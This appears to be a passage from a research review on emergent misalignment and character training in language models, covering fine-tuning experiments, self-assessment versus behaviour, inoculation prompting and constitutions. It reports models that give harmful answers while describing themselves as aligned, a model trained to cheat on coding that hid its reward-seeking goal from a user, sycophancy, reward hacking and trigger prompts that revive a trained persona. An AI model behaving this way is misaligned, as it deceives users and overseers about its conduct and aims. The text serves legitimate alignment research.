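Later work found that models trained on the teaching control can also give misaligned answers. When Dubiński and colleagues reworded the test questions to resemble the teaching requests, GPT-4.1 models trained on that control gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, and GPT-4o models 0.3%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that the innocent explanation did not reduce misalignment in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

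The contrast with secure code has held up better. Costa and Vicente compared training on insecure and secure code in four model families, using a judge that scored alignment out of 100. GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 42 after training on insecure code and stayed at 94 after training on secure code. Secure code lowered the scores of two Qwen models, but by much less than insecure code did. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast between bad and good advice.

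### From conduct to persona

These experiments can test an assumption of the persona view, that a model's conduct and its self-description belong to the same character. If training on bad conduct changes the whole character, the model should also start to describe itself as bad. If the model doesn't, there is less reason to expect training on self-description to change conduct. The experiments can't show that teaching a model to sound humble would make it act humbly, because they train conduct and then examine self-description, not the reverse.

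A model's self-description could still predict its behavior better than its behavior predicts its self-description. Someone who says they enjoy hurting people probably does hurt them, but most people who hurt others don't announce it. Claims to good traits are weaker evidence, since many arrogant people call themselves humble.

Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code study, also favours the persona explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). He argues that pretraining text contains few characters who sabotage Python code but are honest about everything else, so a generally malicious character is more probable from the start. He adds that the team doesn't have a full explanation.

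For another experiment, the same group wrote 90 questions about topics such as a favourite composer, with harmless first-person answers that fit Hitler's biography. The answers identify Hitler only when taken together. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on these answers mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When a prompt asked for the format used in the 90 answers, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to other questions 11% of the time.

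So training on first-person answers with no harmful content can change the opinions a model expresses. But these answers identified one man whose views the model already knew well, while phrases like "I could be wrong" fit many speakers who behave differently from one another.

### Saying what the model doesn't believe

Training a model on text it represents as false can also change its behaviour. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. As the maths answers became more wrong, the model's rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%.

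They also trained 12 separate models, each on a single false fact. Every model asserted its false fact afterwards. The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to measure whether the model still represented the true version as more likely. With one outlier excluded, this remaining belief in the true version correlated at 0.96 with misaligned answers on one set of questions. When the training text described a coherent world in which the false fact was true, the model came to believe the false fact more and usually became less misaligned.

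This suggests how rewarding a model's self-descriptions could do harm. If a model represents "I always welcome correction" as untrue of itself, training it to say this might teach it to be dishonest. This is speculative because the experiment used facts about the world, not claims about the model. It also has some evidence against it, since GPT-4.1 learned to say that it was running on a toaster in the consciousness experiments and its behaviour didn't change significantly.

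### Self-ratings that rise and fall with harm

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether a model's self-description follows its behavior both when it becomes misaligned and when it is realigned. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to reverse the misalignment by training on correct answers or secure code. Including the three original models, this gave them 15 models.

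To measure harmful conduct, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts, such as requests for insults or illegal advice, and kept the worst of ten answers to each. To measure self-assessment, they had each model assess itself on pairs of traits such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. The model chose a label, gave two kinds of rating, or answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. The researchers also asked what each model would prefer to do in hypothetical situations, and they call these stated preferences "intentions".

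The scores in the table are averaged over the three sizes and run from 0 (least harmful) to 1 (most harmful). The original models scored close to zero throughout.

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmful intentions | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

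Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between harmful answers and self-assessed harmfulness was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking a model about itself can give useful information about its safety.

The correlation overstates how well self-assessment works in general. The 15 models are three originals and versions trained from them, and the training took some from almost harmless to very harmful. Any measure that detects such a large change will correlate well. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found an average correlation of only 0.09 between ordinary models' self-reports and human ratings of their behaviour.

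The table also shows a mismatch between behavior and self-description. The models retrained on 800 correct trivia answers were slightly more harmful than those trained on insecure code (0.43 against 0.39), but rated themselves as much less harmful (0.14 against 0.36). The mismatch came mainly from the two smaller models, which remained harmful after retraining but no longer rated themselves that way. Retraining cut the largest model's harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18.

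### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) compared more kinds of training data and found a larger mismatch. They trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, one on insecure code and one each on bad advice about finance, extreme sports, medicine, security and law. They asked each version 350 questions, mostly on sensitive or dangerous topics, had a judge model score the answers from 1 to 5, and counted any answer scoring above 3 as harmful.

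They then showed each version 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned one, and asked which system it resembled more. In a recognition test, they showed each version one of its own answers next to an alternative with the opposite level of harm, and asked which it would be more likely to write. They repeated both tests on Llama 3.1 70B.

| Measure | Finance, sports and medicine | Insecure code, security and law |
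|---|---|---|
| Qwen chose the misaligned description | 96–100% | 0% |
| Llama chose the misaligned description | 76–95% | 1–14% |
| Questions that Qwen answered harmfully at least once in ten tries | 87–93% | 65–97% |
| Llama recognised its own harmful answers | 67–90% | 25–41% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the middle column coherent personas, because these models act badly and say so. The models in the last column are called inverted personas. The security and law versions of Qwen were among the most harmful of the six, yet they chose the aligned description every time.

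In the recognition test, the coherent models were not especially good at identifying their own answers. The finance version of Qwen identified 99% of its harmful answers as its own, but it recognised its harmless ones no more often than chance. The insecure-code version identified 97% of its harmless answers and only 14% of its harmful ones. Both versions behaved as if they were picking whichever answer matched a fixed self-description. When rating the harmfulness of particular answers, the coherent and inverted models made similar errors, so the inverted models don't seem to be worse at recognising harm.

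The split is probably less sharp than the 0% suggests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the inverted versions of Qwen rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original. This shift towards misalignment stayed below the midpoint, so it doesn't show up when the model has to choose between two descriptions. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code gave themselves a similar score in the earlier study, so the two studies agree more closely than their main results suggest.

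Taking the worst of ten answers also makes harm look more common than it is. If a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, independently on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, which matches the figure for the insecure-code version of Qwen. A model like this could call itself mostly aligned and be right about most of its answers. At 20% per try the figure would be 89%, so even the higher rates in the table don't show that a model is usually harmful.

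The descriptions may have affected the choice. In one example, a misaligned system calls gender equality unnecessary, which may not sound much like a model that learned to write unsafe code. The recognition test doesn't have this problem, and it divided the models the same way. But each version of Qwen came from a single training run, and nobody yet knows which property of the datasets produces the split.

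### Separate directions for speech and action

To see whether harm and self-assessment are related inside the models, Weckauff and colleagues computed two directions from each model's activations, by subtracting averages as with persona vectors. The harm direction contrasts harmful answers with harmless ones. The self-assessment direction contrasts replies in which the model rated itself as misaligned with those in which it rated itself as aligned. They compared the directions by the cosine of the angle between them:

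cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine was close to 0 in every model, which suggests that the models represent harmful behaviour and self-assessment separately.

This finding is preliminary, and it can't explain the split, because the directions were also nearly perpendicular in the coherent models. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The directions also came from different tasks, the harm direction from ordinary answers and the self-assessment direction from ratings and forced choices. The result is evidence against a single direction that controls both harmful answers and self-assessment, but training could still change two separate directions together.

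*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether self-description and behavior can change separately, by steering four small open models. The models played two games in which continuing for a larger reward risks losing it, and they filled in two questionnaires. Steering directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed play in none of 40 combinations. Directions built from the models' own choices in a game changed play in all 16 combinations but had little effect on self-reports.

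The researchers then combined a direction that affects play with one that affects self-reports, giving them opposite signs. In 69% to 89% of these combinations, the models reported one attitude to risk and acted on the opposite one. Steering can therefore make a model's self-reports contradict its behavior, though steering isn't training. The directions that changed play also kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they may represent little more than a habit of turning over many cards, which is too narrow to count as a willingness to take risks.

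### Training self-description before or after harm

In one experiment, Weckauff and colleagues trained self-description and harmful conduct one after the other. For self-description, they used the 600 answers from *Consciousness Cluster*, in which an AI claims to be conscious. For harmful conduct, they used bad advice on finance, sports or medicine. For comparison, they made one dataset in which the AI denies being conscious and another in which it claims to be self-aware.

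Models given the consciousness training before the bad advice rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but their harmful answers hardly changed. This is close to a change in display without a change in conduct. However, the bad advice alone already made models harmful, so there may have been little room for an increase. The experiment also left out the datasets that produce inverted personas, so it doesn't show whether earlier training on self-description could make models trained on those datasets describe themselves more accurately.

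Training the models to claim consciousness after training them on bad advice reduced both harmful answers and self-rated misalignment. Training them to deny consciousness reduced harmful answers by a similar amount, so the claim to be conscious can't have been the cause. Extra training may explain some of the drop, but training on the self-awareness data didn't have the same effect. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that both consciousness datasets may have strengthened the ordinary assistant persona, because both show an AI system reflecting on its own nature. If so, training on self-description did improve the models' conduct, but through this shared feature.

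### One character or separate traits?

There is good evidence that different kinds of harmful training rely on something shared within the model. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B process the same responses after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations formed similar patterns across four unrelated domains. Blocking these patterns during training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random patterns of the same size had no effect. Adding the patterns to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers.

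About 82% of the shared pattern also lay outside a similar pattern for writing style, so it doesn't appear to be mainly a way of talking. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the effect wasn't specific to the wider misbehaviour. Nadaf measured behaviour and not self-description, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's self-description depends on the same pattern.

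Vetter and colleagues found a hint that a model's self-description might follow its misbehavior. In four open models, harmful training strengthened features related to deception and manipulation and weakened features related to the model's identity as an assistant. They also found that training on human-written documents about villains didn't reliably make models misaligned, while training on question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents did. As in the experiments on beliefs about the self, the effect was stronger when the model learned the text as its own replies.

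The inverted models are harder to explain with a single character. Weckauff and colleagues lean towards the explanation that training strengthened the models' harmful traits but did little to the traits that determine self-description. A simpler version is that the models kept describing themselves the way assistants normally do. Blandfort and Pawar tested models that had no harmful training, and these also understated their harmful behaviour.

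If training on insecure code damages the persona, making a model's characters as unstable as Costa and Vicente found, the model's self-description might also fail to match its conduct. But the inverted versions of Qwen chose the aligned description every time, which doesn't look like random inconsistency.

A dishonest character would also act badly and call itself good. Evans described a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that it really wanted as much reward as possible, but then told the user that it aimed to be helpful and harmless. Training on code with hidden flaws could teach a model to deceive in this way. But bad medical advice also misleads the user, and the models trained on it chose the misaligned description.

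If the persona view can explain both kinds of model after the fact, neither is strong evidence for it. I think the results best fit a loose connection between self-description and behavior. The two often change together, but how much self-description changes depends on the training data. A developer who trains a model to call itself humble can't rely on this connection to make it act humbly.

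## How far does a trained trait spread, and can the spread be limited?

If training has given a model a disposition, the trait should also appear on topics the training left out. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this by fine-tuning five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters either to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic by agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. The training examples of unsafe advice were about medicine or extreme sports, and the tests also covered cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. The training examples of sycophancy were about law or medicine, and the tests also covered finance, security and sport. A judge model classified each answer by whether it showed the trait.

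The researchers repeated the training with many different settings, so some versions of the model barely learned the trait and others showed it in almost every answer. They could then check whether a version's rate of showing the trait on the trained topic predicted its rate on other topics.

### A straight line between topics

Rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they bunch up at the ends and rarely form a straight line. The probit transform stretches them out. It replaces a rate *p* with *z* = Φ⁻¹(*p*), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Mukherjee and colleagues then fitted a line for each pair of topics:

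z_out = α + β · z_in

Here z_in is computed from the rate on the trained topic and z_out from the rate on another topic. The slope β measures how fast the trait grows on the other topic as it grows on the trained one, and the intercept α sets the overall level. If α is 0 and β is 1, the trait is equally common on both topics.

When training could change all of a model's layers, the results lay close to such lines. A single line relating the rate of unsafe medical advice to the rate of unsafe home-repair advice accounted for 97% of the variation across all five models. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the versions ranged from hardly trained to heavily trained, and the two rates will rise together for almost any trait that spreads at all.

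A harder test is to fit a line to four of the models and use it to predict the fifth. An *R*² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than guessing the fifth model's average. The median *R*² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, and 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice scored below zero. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, so unsafe advice probably scored lower partly because it varied less. Some models also departed from the common line. For example, the slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

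*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about applying one model's results to another. The researchers measured how post-training strengthened or weakened the effects of prompts that tell a model what kind of person to answer as, such as someone who likes taking risks. They tested 57 such attributes. In two model families, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, the pattern of these changes clearly helped to predict answers to new questions. But when the researchers applied one model's pattern to another and adjusted only its overall strength, the predictions were worse in 40 of 42 cases than those made by scaling every attribute's effect by the same amount. Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less useful. The study measured the effects of prompts, not of training on a trait, so it doesn't contradict the straight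 lines, but it does suggest that developers should measure the spread in their own model before relying on a published slope.

Common ways of restraining fine-tuning had little effect on the slope. Weight decay keeps a model's weights small, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts training to simple changes in those weights. In Qwen2.5-14B, neither changed the slopes for unsafe advice by more than 0.13. Gentler training reduced unsafe advice on other topics mainly because the model learned to give less of it on the trained topic.

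The measured rate of the trait depends heavily on the judge. Of 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs, the main judge labelled 25.4% unsafe, while 4.3% were labelled unsafe under the stricter criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment. The straight-line pattern appeared under both, but much of what spread was careless advice rather than obvious malice.

### Early and late layers

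Text passes through a model's layers in order. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three neighbouring layers at a time. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three.

Suppose, for illustration, that both lines have an intercept of −0.5. If 84% of answers on the trained topic show the trait, z_in is about 1. Training the early layers then gives z_out = −0.5 + 0.63 = 0.13, which means about 55% of answers on other topics show the trait. Training the late layers gives z_out = −0.5 + 0.37 = −0.13, or about 45%.

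| Rate on the trained topic | Rate elsewhere, early layers | Rate elsewhere, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 78% | 59% |

With equal intercepts, training the late layers limits the spread only if the model shows the trait in more than half of its answers on the trained topic. The real results were similar. Mukherjee and colleagues compared early-layer and late-layer versions that gave unsafe advice on the trained topic at nearly the same rate. In the median comparison, the late-layer version gave unsafe advice on another topic 2 percentage points less often. Where both versions gave unsafe advice at least half the time on the trained topic, the difference was 28 points.

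Nobody yet knows why depth matters. When the researchers steered a model's activations instead of training it, the middle layers had the strongest effect, and the slope didn't fall steadily with depth.

Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as common on new topics as on the trained one, whether the researchers trained early or late layers. There was no sign that training the late layers added a style while training the early ones did something broader. That difference might have appeared if sycophancy were a style that a model applies just before it answers.

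However, the claim that style is separable is about wording and conduct, not a network's layers, and this experiment didn't test the two separately. In one training example, the reply tells the user "You are absolutely right" and then recommends sending confidential company information to a competitor. The judge scored the flattering wording and the harmful conduct together, so the results don't show whether either would have spread alone.

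A trait's spread to new topics is also weak evidence of a disposition, since a habit of style can spread the same way. The sycophancy tests may have been especially easy to generalize to. The questions on all five topics came from the same earlier study, and in both training examples that the paper prints, the user gives a name and says "I believe that". A model could do well by learning to endorse whatever follows those words.

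All the tests also used written answers to questions, and a persona learned in chat may not carry over to other work, such as editing files. A model that is sycophantic in chat might or might not approve a user's mistaken change to a file.

### Asking for the trait during training

Another way to limit the spread is to change the prompts in the training data but not the replies. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, gave each training example an instruction that asked for the trait they didn't want the model to learn. They removed the instruction when they tested the model.

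In a simple experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model would learn both habits and use them on other topics. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

The method also works on harmful behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that three models of 6.9 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to 6.6–7.3% of questions after training on narrow bad behaviour without an inoculating instruction. When training included an instruction that strongly called for the trait, the rate fell to 0.2–0.3%. The paper also reports that such instructions worked better than placebo prompts.

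The persona view has a natural explanation for this. In the worked example of a persona update, warm replies counted against the neutral character because it rarely gave them. If the user had asked for warmth and all three characters would have complied equally often, a warm reply would not have been evidence about which one was speaking.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a simpler account that doesn't mention characters:

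change in ordinary use = *k* × (level of the trait in the examples − level the instruction already produces)

The factor *k* measures how much of what the model learns with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. Suppose a model's ordinary answers score 20 out of 100 for playfulness and the training examples score 80. With *k* at 1, training on the examples without any instruction adds 60 points. If an instruction to be playful already raises the model's answers to 75, the model has only 5 points left to learn, and its ordinary answers rise from 20 to 25. In tests on GPT-4.1 mini, *k* was usually close to 1. As the formula predicts, instructions that brought out more of an unwanted trait before training were mostly better at stopping the model from learning it.

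For character training, this suggests that training a model to display a trait on request does little to change its default behaviour. A developer might tell a model to be humble, collect its replies and train the model on them. If the instruction stays in the training data, the model will learn mostly to be humble when told to. Removing the instruction should make the trait spread further.

According to the formula, an instruction does little to contain a habit if it produces little of that habit. OpenAI's "Nerdy" setting asked for a nerdy manner and presumably didn't mention goblins, so the spread of goblins and other creature words beyond that setting is probably not a counterexample.

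### Praise without agreement, and agreement without correction

One experiment by Wichers and colleagues distinguishes displaying a trait from acting on it. They trained the small model Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user proposes an answer to a maths problem and the assistant praises the user, confirms the answer and works through the problem. The user was always right in these examples, but the model learned to confirm wrong answers too.

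Adding an instruction to praise the user made the trained model praise users less, but in most cases it still agreed with wrong answers at least as often as before. To reduce the agreement, the researchers had to use instructions that asked for agreement instead of praise, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct." Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made that instruction much less effective.

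This is fairly direct evidence that training can change how sycophantic a model sounds without changing whether it gives in. But the model had only 2 billion parameters, and the evidence is about limiting the display of a trait, while most character training tries to add one. Other traits were harder to separate. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness kept the model from learning empathy as well as playfulness. They suggest that playful replies tend to be empathetic too, so asking for one trait also produces some of the other.

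Even when inoculation reduces agreement, the model may not become more honest. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports a stricter version of the maths test, with 16 instructions in two positions. Placing the instruction after the user's message worked better, cutting sycophantic agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average. But in every condition, the models both rejected the user's answer and gave the right one less than 0.6% of the time. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided committing themselves, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's false answer or reasoning.

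A test that counted only agreement would show this as a large improvement. But to be humble or honest, the model has to replace the bad habit with better behavior, and training that only suppresses the habit doesn't teach it that behavior.

### When the trait comes back

After inoculation, a prompt can still bring out the trait. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a set of harmless-looking biographical answers. Training on those answers had led GPT-4.1 to give its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They trained ten new models on the answers with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave the name at most 1% of the time when tested without the instruction. But when the instruction was included, the models gave the name almost every time, far more often than with no inoculation. In some models, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected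 characters brought the persona back.

Mixing bad examples with good ones can also leave misalignment that shows up when a prompt resembles the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 90% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful chat. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on standard questions but reached 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

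The prompts that revive a trait don't always look like the training prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similarity in a model's activations is a better predictor of which prompts will revive a trait than similarity in wording or meaning. The study covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, and the link is only a correlation. If the link holds more widely, a developer can't find all the risky prompts by reading them.

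These results also suggest that some of the benefit of inoculation doesn't depend on what the instruction asks for. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a fixed but arbitrary prompt during training can stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent, because the model learns to show the trait only in that context. The same thing can happen to a trait the developer wants, so a humble manner learned under a standard set of instructions might weaken when a customer replaces them. Learning to link the trait to a prompt can't fully explain inoculation, because Tan and colleagues found that a placebo instruction, closely matched to one that worked, didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

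According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also notes that in reinforcement learning the method only partly protects against reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

Most of the experiments here trained models on fixed examples, often written by another model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own replies, which may make the trait less likely to return. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong trivia answers, with an instruction that asked for them. When they restored the instruction and asked unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the trivia answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Instructions that merely resembled the original, or asked for the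 opposite, brought out misaligned answers only when another model had written the trivia answers.

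## Does character training reach beyond chat?

Developers want an assistant's character to hold in all its work, including tasks where it edits files, uses tools or sends messages with little supervision. But most character training consists of conversations.

### From a list of traits to a constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes the company's first version of character training. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, including a statement that Claude doesn't just say what it thinks people want to hear. Claude then wrote messages from imaginary users that were relevant to a trait, wrote several replies to each message in line with its character, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted that character. Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. No human rated the replies, but researchers checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.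 Lambert quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who likes the method because it is as if Claude were training its own character.

This kind of ranking can reward only conduct that shows in the reply. It can reward a model for telling users they are mistaken, but not for actually checking a file before saying it has done so.

Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that wasn't in its instructions. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Askell confirmed Anthropic had used the document in training, and that the company published a full version of more than 35,000 tokens in January 2026. The previous constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains what Anthropic wants and why. Claude uses it to write several kinds of training data, including documents about the constitution, conversations where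 it might be relevant, replies that fit it and rankings of replies. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not match the document. Since the company now combines several kinds of training, outsiders can't tell which one caused a given change in Claude.

### A public version of the method

Companies don't publish enough detail for others to repeat their character training, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built a public version, described in *Open Character Training* (2025). They used it to give 11 personas to each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The sarcastic, caring and poetic assistants that all refused to say where to buy steroids came from this project.

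The researchers first wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. Interconnects contrasts this form ("I am…") with Anthropic's earlier principles, which were instructions for choosing between two responses.

A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was then given the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The small model answered the same prompts in its usual way. Preference optimisation made the small model more likely to give the in-character answer and less likely to give its usual one. The two answers could differ in content as well as tone, so this stage could teach the small model both.

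In the last stage, the small model went through supervised fine-tuning on 12,000 texts it had generated itself. For 10,000 of them, it answered ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, for example by writing a long encyclopaedia-style biography. The nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The other 2,000 texts were conversations the model held with itself, playing the same persona on both sides.

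### What the tests measure

Maiya and colleagues measured which traits models favoured from their answers to real users' messages, not from personality questionnaires, because models' self-reports are unreliable. They told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. A judge model then decided which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 answers covering about 150 traits, the researchers calculated how strongly the model favoured each trait. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution.

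This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the model has to act on its choice. But the model acts only by answering in a certain manner, so it could reliably choose to sound supportive and still give a worried user bad advice.

The researchers also tried to make the models drop their personas, for example by telling them to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. They trained a classifier to recognise the 11 personas from the models' ordinary replies, then tested it on replies given after these instructions. Models given a persona by a prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant, while trained personas lasted better on average.

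In a related test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". The researchers scored the classifier with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of replies assigned to a persona that really came from it, and recall is the share of that persona's replies that the classifier found. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing among 11 personas scores about 0.09. Scores for the three models ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 after preference optimisation alone, and from 0.86 to 0.95 after the models also trained on their own reflections and conversations.

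Writing about itself helped a model stay in character. But the classifier's only input is the text, so a model that keeps up a loving tone will pass whether or not it acts with care. This hardly matters for the poetic persona, since a poetic manner is the whole trait. For the loving persona, or for "flourishing", which is meant to be ethical and tell hard truths, the test shows only that the display is stable.

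A judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, also rated the trained models' answers as more coherent than those of prompted or steered models. Coherence matters to users but is weak evidence about conduct. GLM 4.5 Air had also supplied the in-character answers, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

Their ability tests come closer to measuring conduct. The constitution for the "misaligned" persona calls for advice that sounds plausible but may mislead. Training on it lowered scores by 8 to 19 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The training answers for this persona were often subtly wrong, so the models had learned from examples of misleading answers.

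The flourishing persona showed no matching gain. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 3.0 points in Llama and 6.8 in Qwen, and rose by 0.6 in Gemma. Training on a constitution about telling hard truths did not make the models noticeably better at avoiding false statements. This doesn't show that the persona was dishonest, because a candid model can still be mistaken.

### Personas in work emails

In May 2026, another researcher tested ten of the personas on agent tasks. Each model received long instructions and a list of tools, then worked through a task with simulated tool results until it sent an email. The researcher used the original study's classifier to identify the persona from the email's body. The classifier's F1 score was 0.86 to 0.94 on chat replies, close to the original results, but only 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails.

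Some of the character carried over to emails. Emails from the untrained models scored near chance, and those from models trained only with preference optimisation scored 0.18 to 0.26. Training on the models' own reflections and conversations therefore helped outside chat too, although the results varied widely between personas.

A reader suggested that the models might suppress their character in emails generally, not just when working as agents. To check, the researcher removed the agent instructions and asked the models to draft an email instead of sending one. Most of the drop came from the agent set-up, and a smaller part from the email format. This also makes it less likely that the classifier, which was trained on chat, couldn't recognise a persona in an email.

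But a model can score low and still have the trait. People with a sarcastic sense of humour usually keep it out of work emails, and a poetic assistant should probably confirm a delivery date in ordinary prose. The classifier can't distinguish such discretion from a lost trait. A better test would use tasks in which the trait affects what the model should do. For example, the loving persona could come across a message from a colleague in distress, or the flourishing one could find a mistake that its user would rather not hear about.

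A model's behaviour can also differ between chat and agent tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises an Anthropic study of a model that had become misaligned under realistic conditions. Standard alignment training made the model behave safely on chat-like prompts, but the model still misbehaved on agent tasks.

### Training a model to avoid risk

Some traits can be measured by a model's choices, regardless of its tone. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to be cautious with money and other resources. The hope is that a misaligned but cautious AI would accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than risk a rebellion.

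Their constitutions describe the trait in words ("I am risk-averse") and also specify how strong it should be. An amount of *x* dollars has the value

u(*x*) = −e^(−0.01*x*)

and a gamble *X* is worth the same as a guaranteed payment of

CE(*X*) = −100 × ln E[e^(−0.01*X*)]

where E is the average over the possible outcomes. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 = 0.684, so the gamble is worth about $38. The model should prefer a guaranteed $40. But a 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138, so it should turn down a guaranteed $5. A model that avoids every gamble has become timid and hasn't learned the intended trait.

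During training, each model replied to 960 open-ended decision problems. A frozen copy of the model, with the constitution in its prompt, calculated the probability of each word in the replies, and training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The researchers kept simple choices between numerical gambles out of the training data to use as a test.

The models were also tested on decisions inside larger pieces of work, decisions that required a tool call, and two other changes of format. On average across these four tests, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, while models trained directly on numerical gambles did so 46% to 57% of the time. On the Gemma models, though, direct training worked as well or better. The Qwen figures are also for the best of 12 constitutions, so a developer who wrote just one might do worse.

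This is fairly good evidence that training on a described character can change decisions in unfamiliar formats. On all four models, constitutions that described the model's character also worked better than constitutions that gave it procedures to follow, as the persona selection model would predict. However, the training replies were about making decisions, so the models practised the relevant conduct as well as a cautious way of talking.

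Training didn't always produce the intended trait. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models also shifted toward preferring immediate rewards, though the constitution didn't include this trait.

### Honesty in coding tasks

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that the trait transferred less readily to agent work. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on constitutions with five rules, including honesty, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They first used synthetic documents and example answers, then reinforcement learning in which a judge model scored answers against the constitution.

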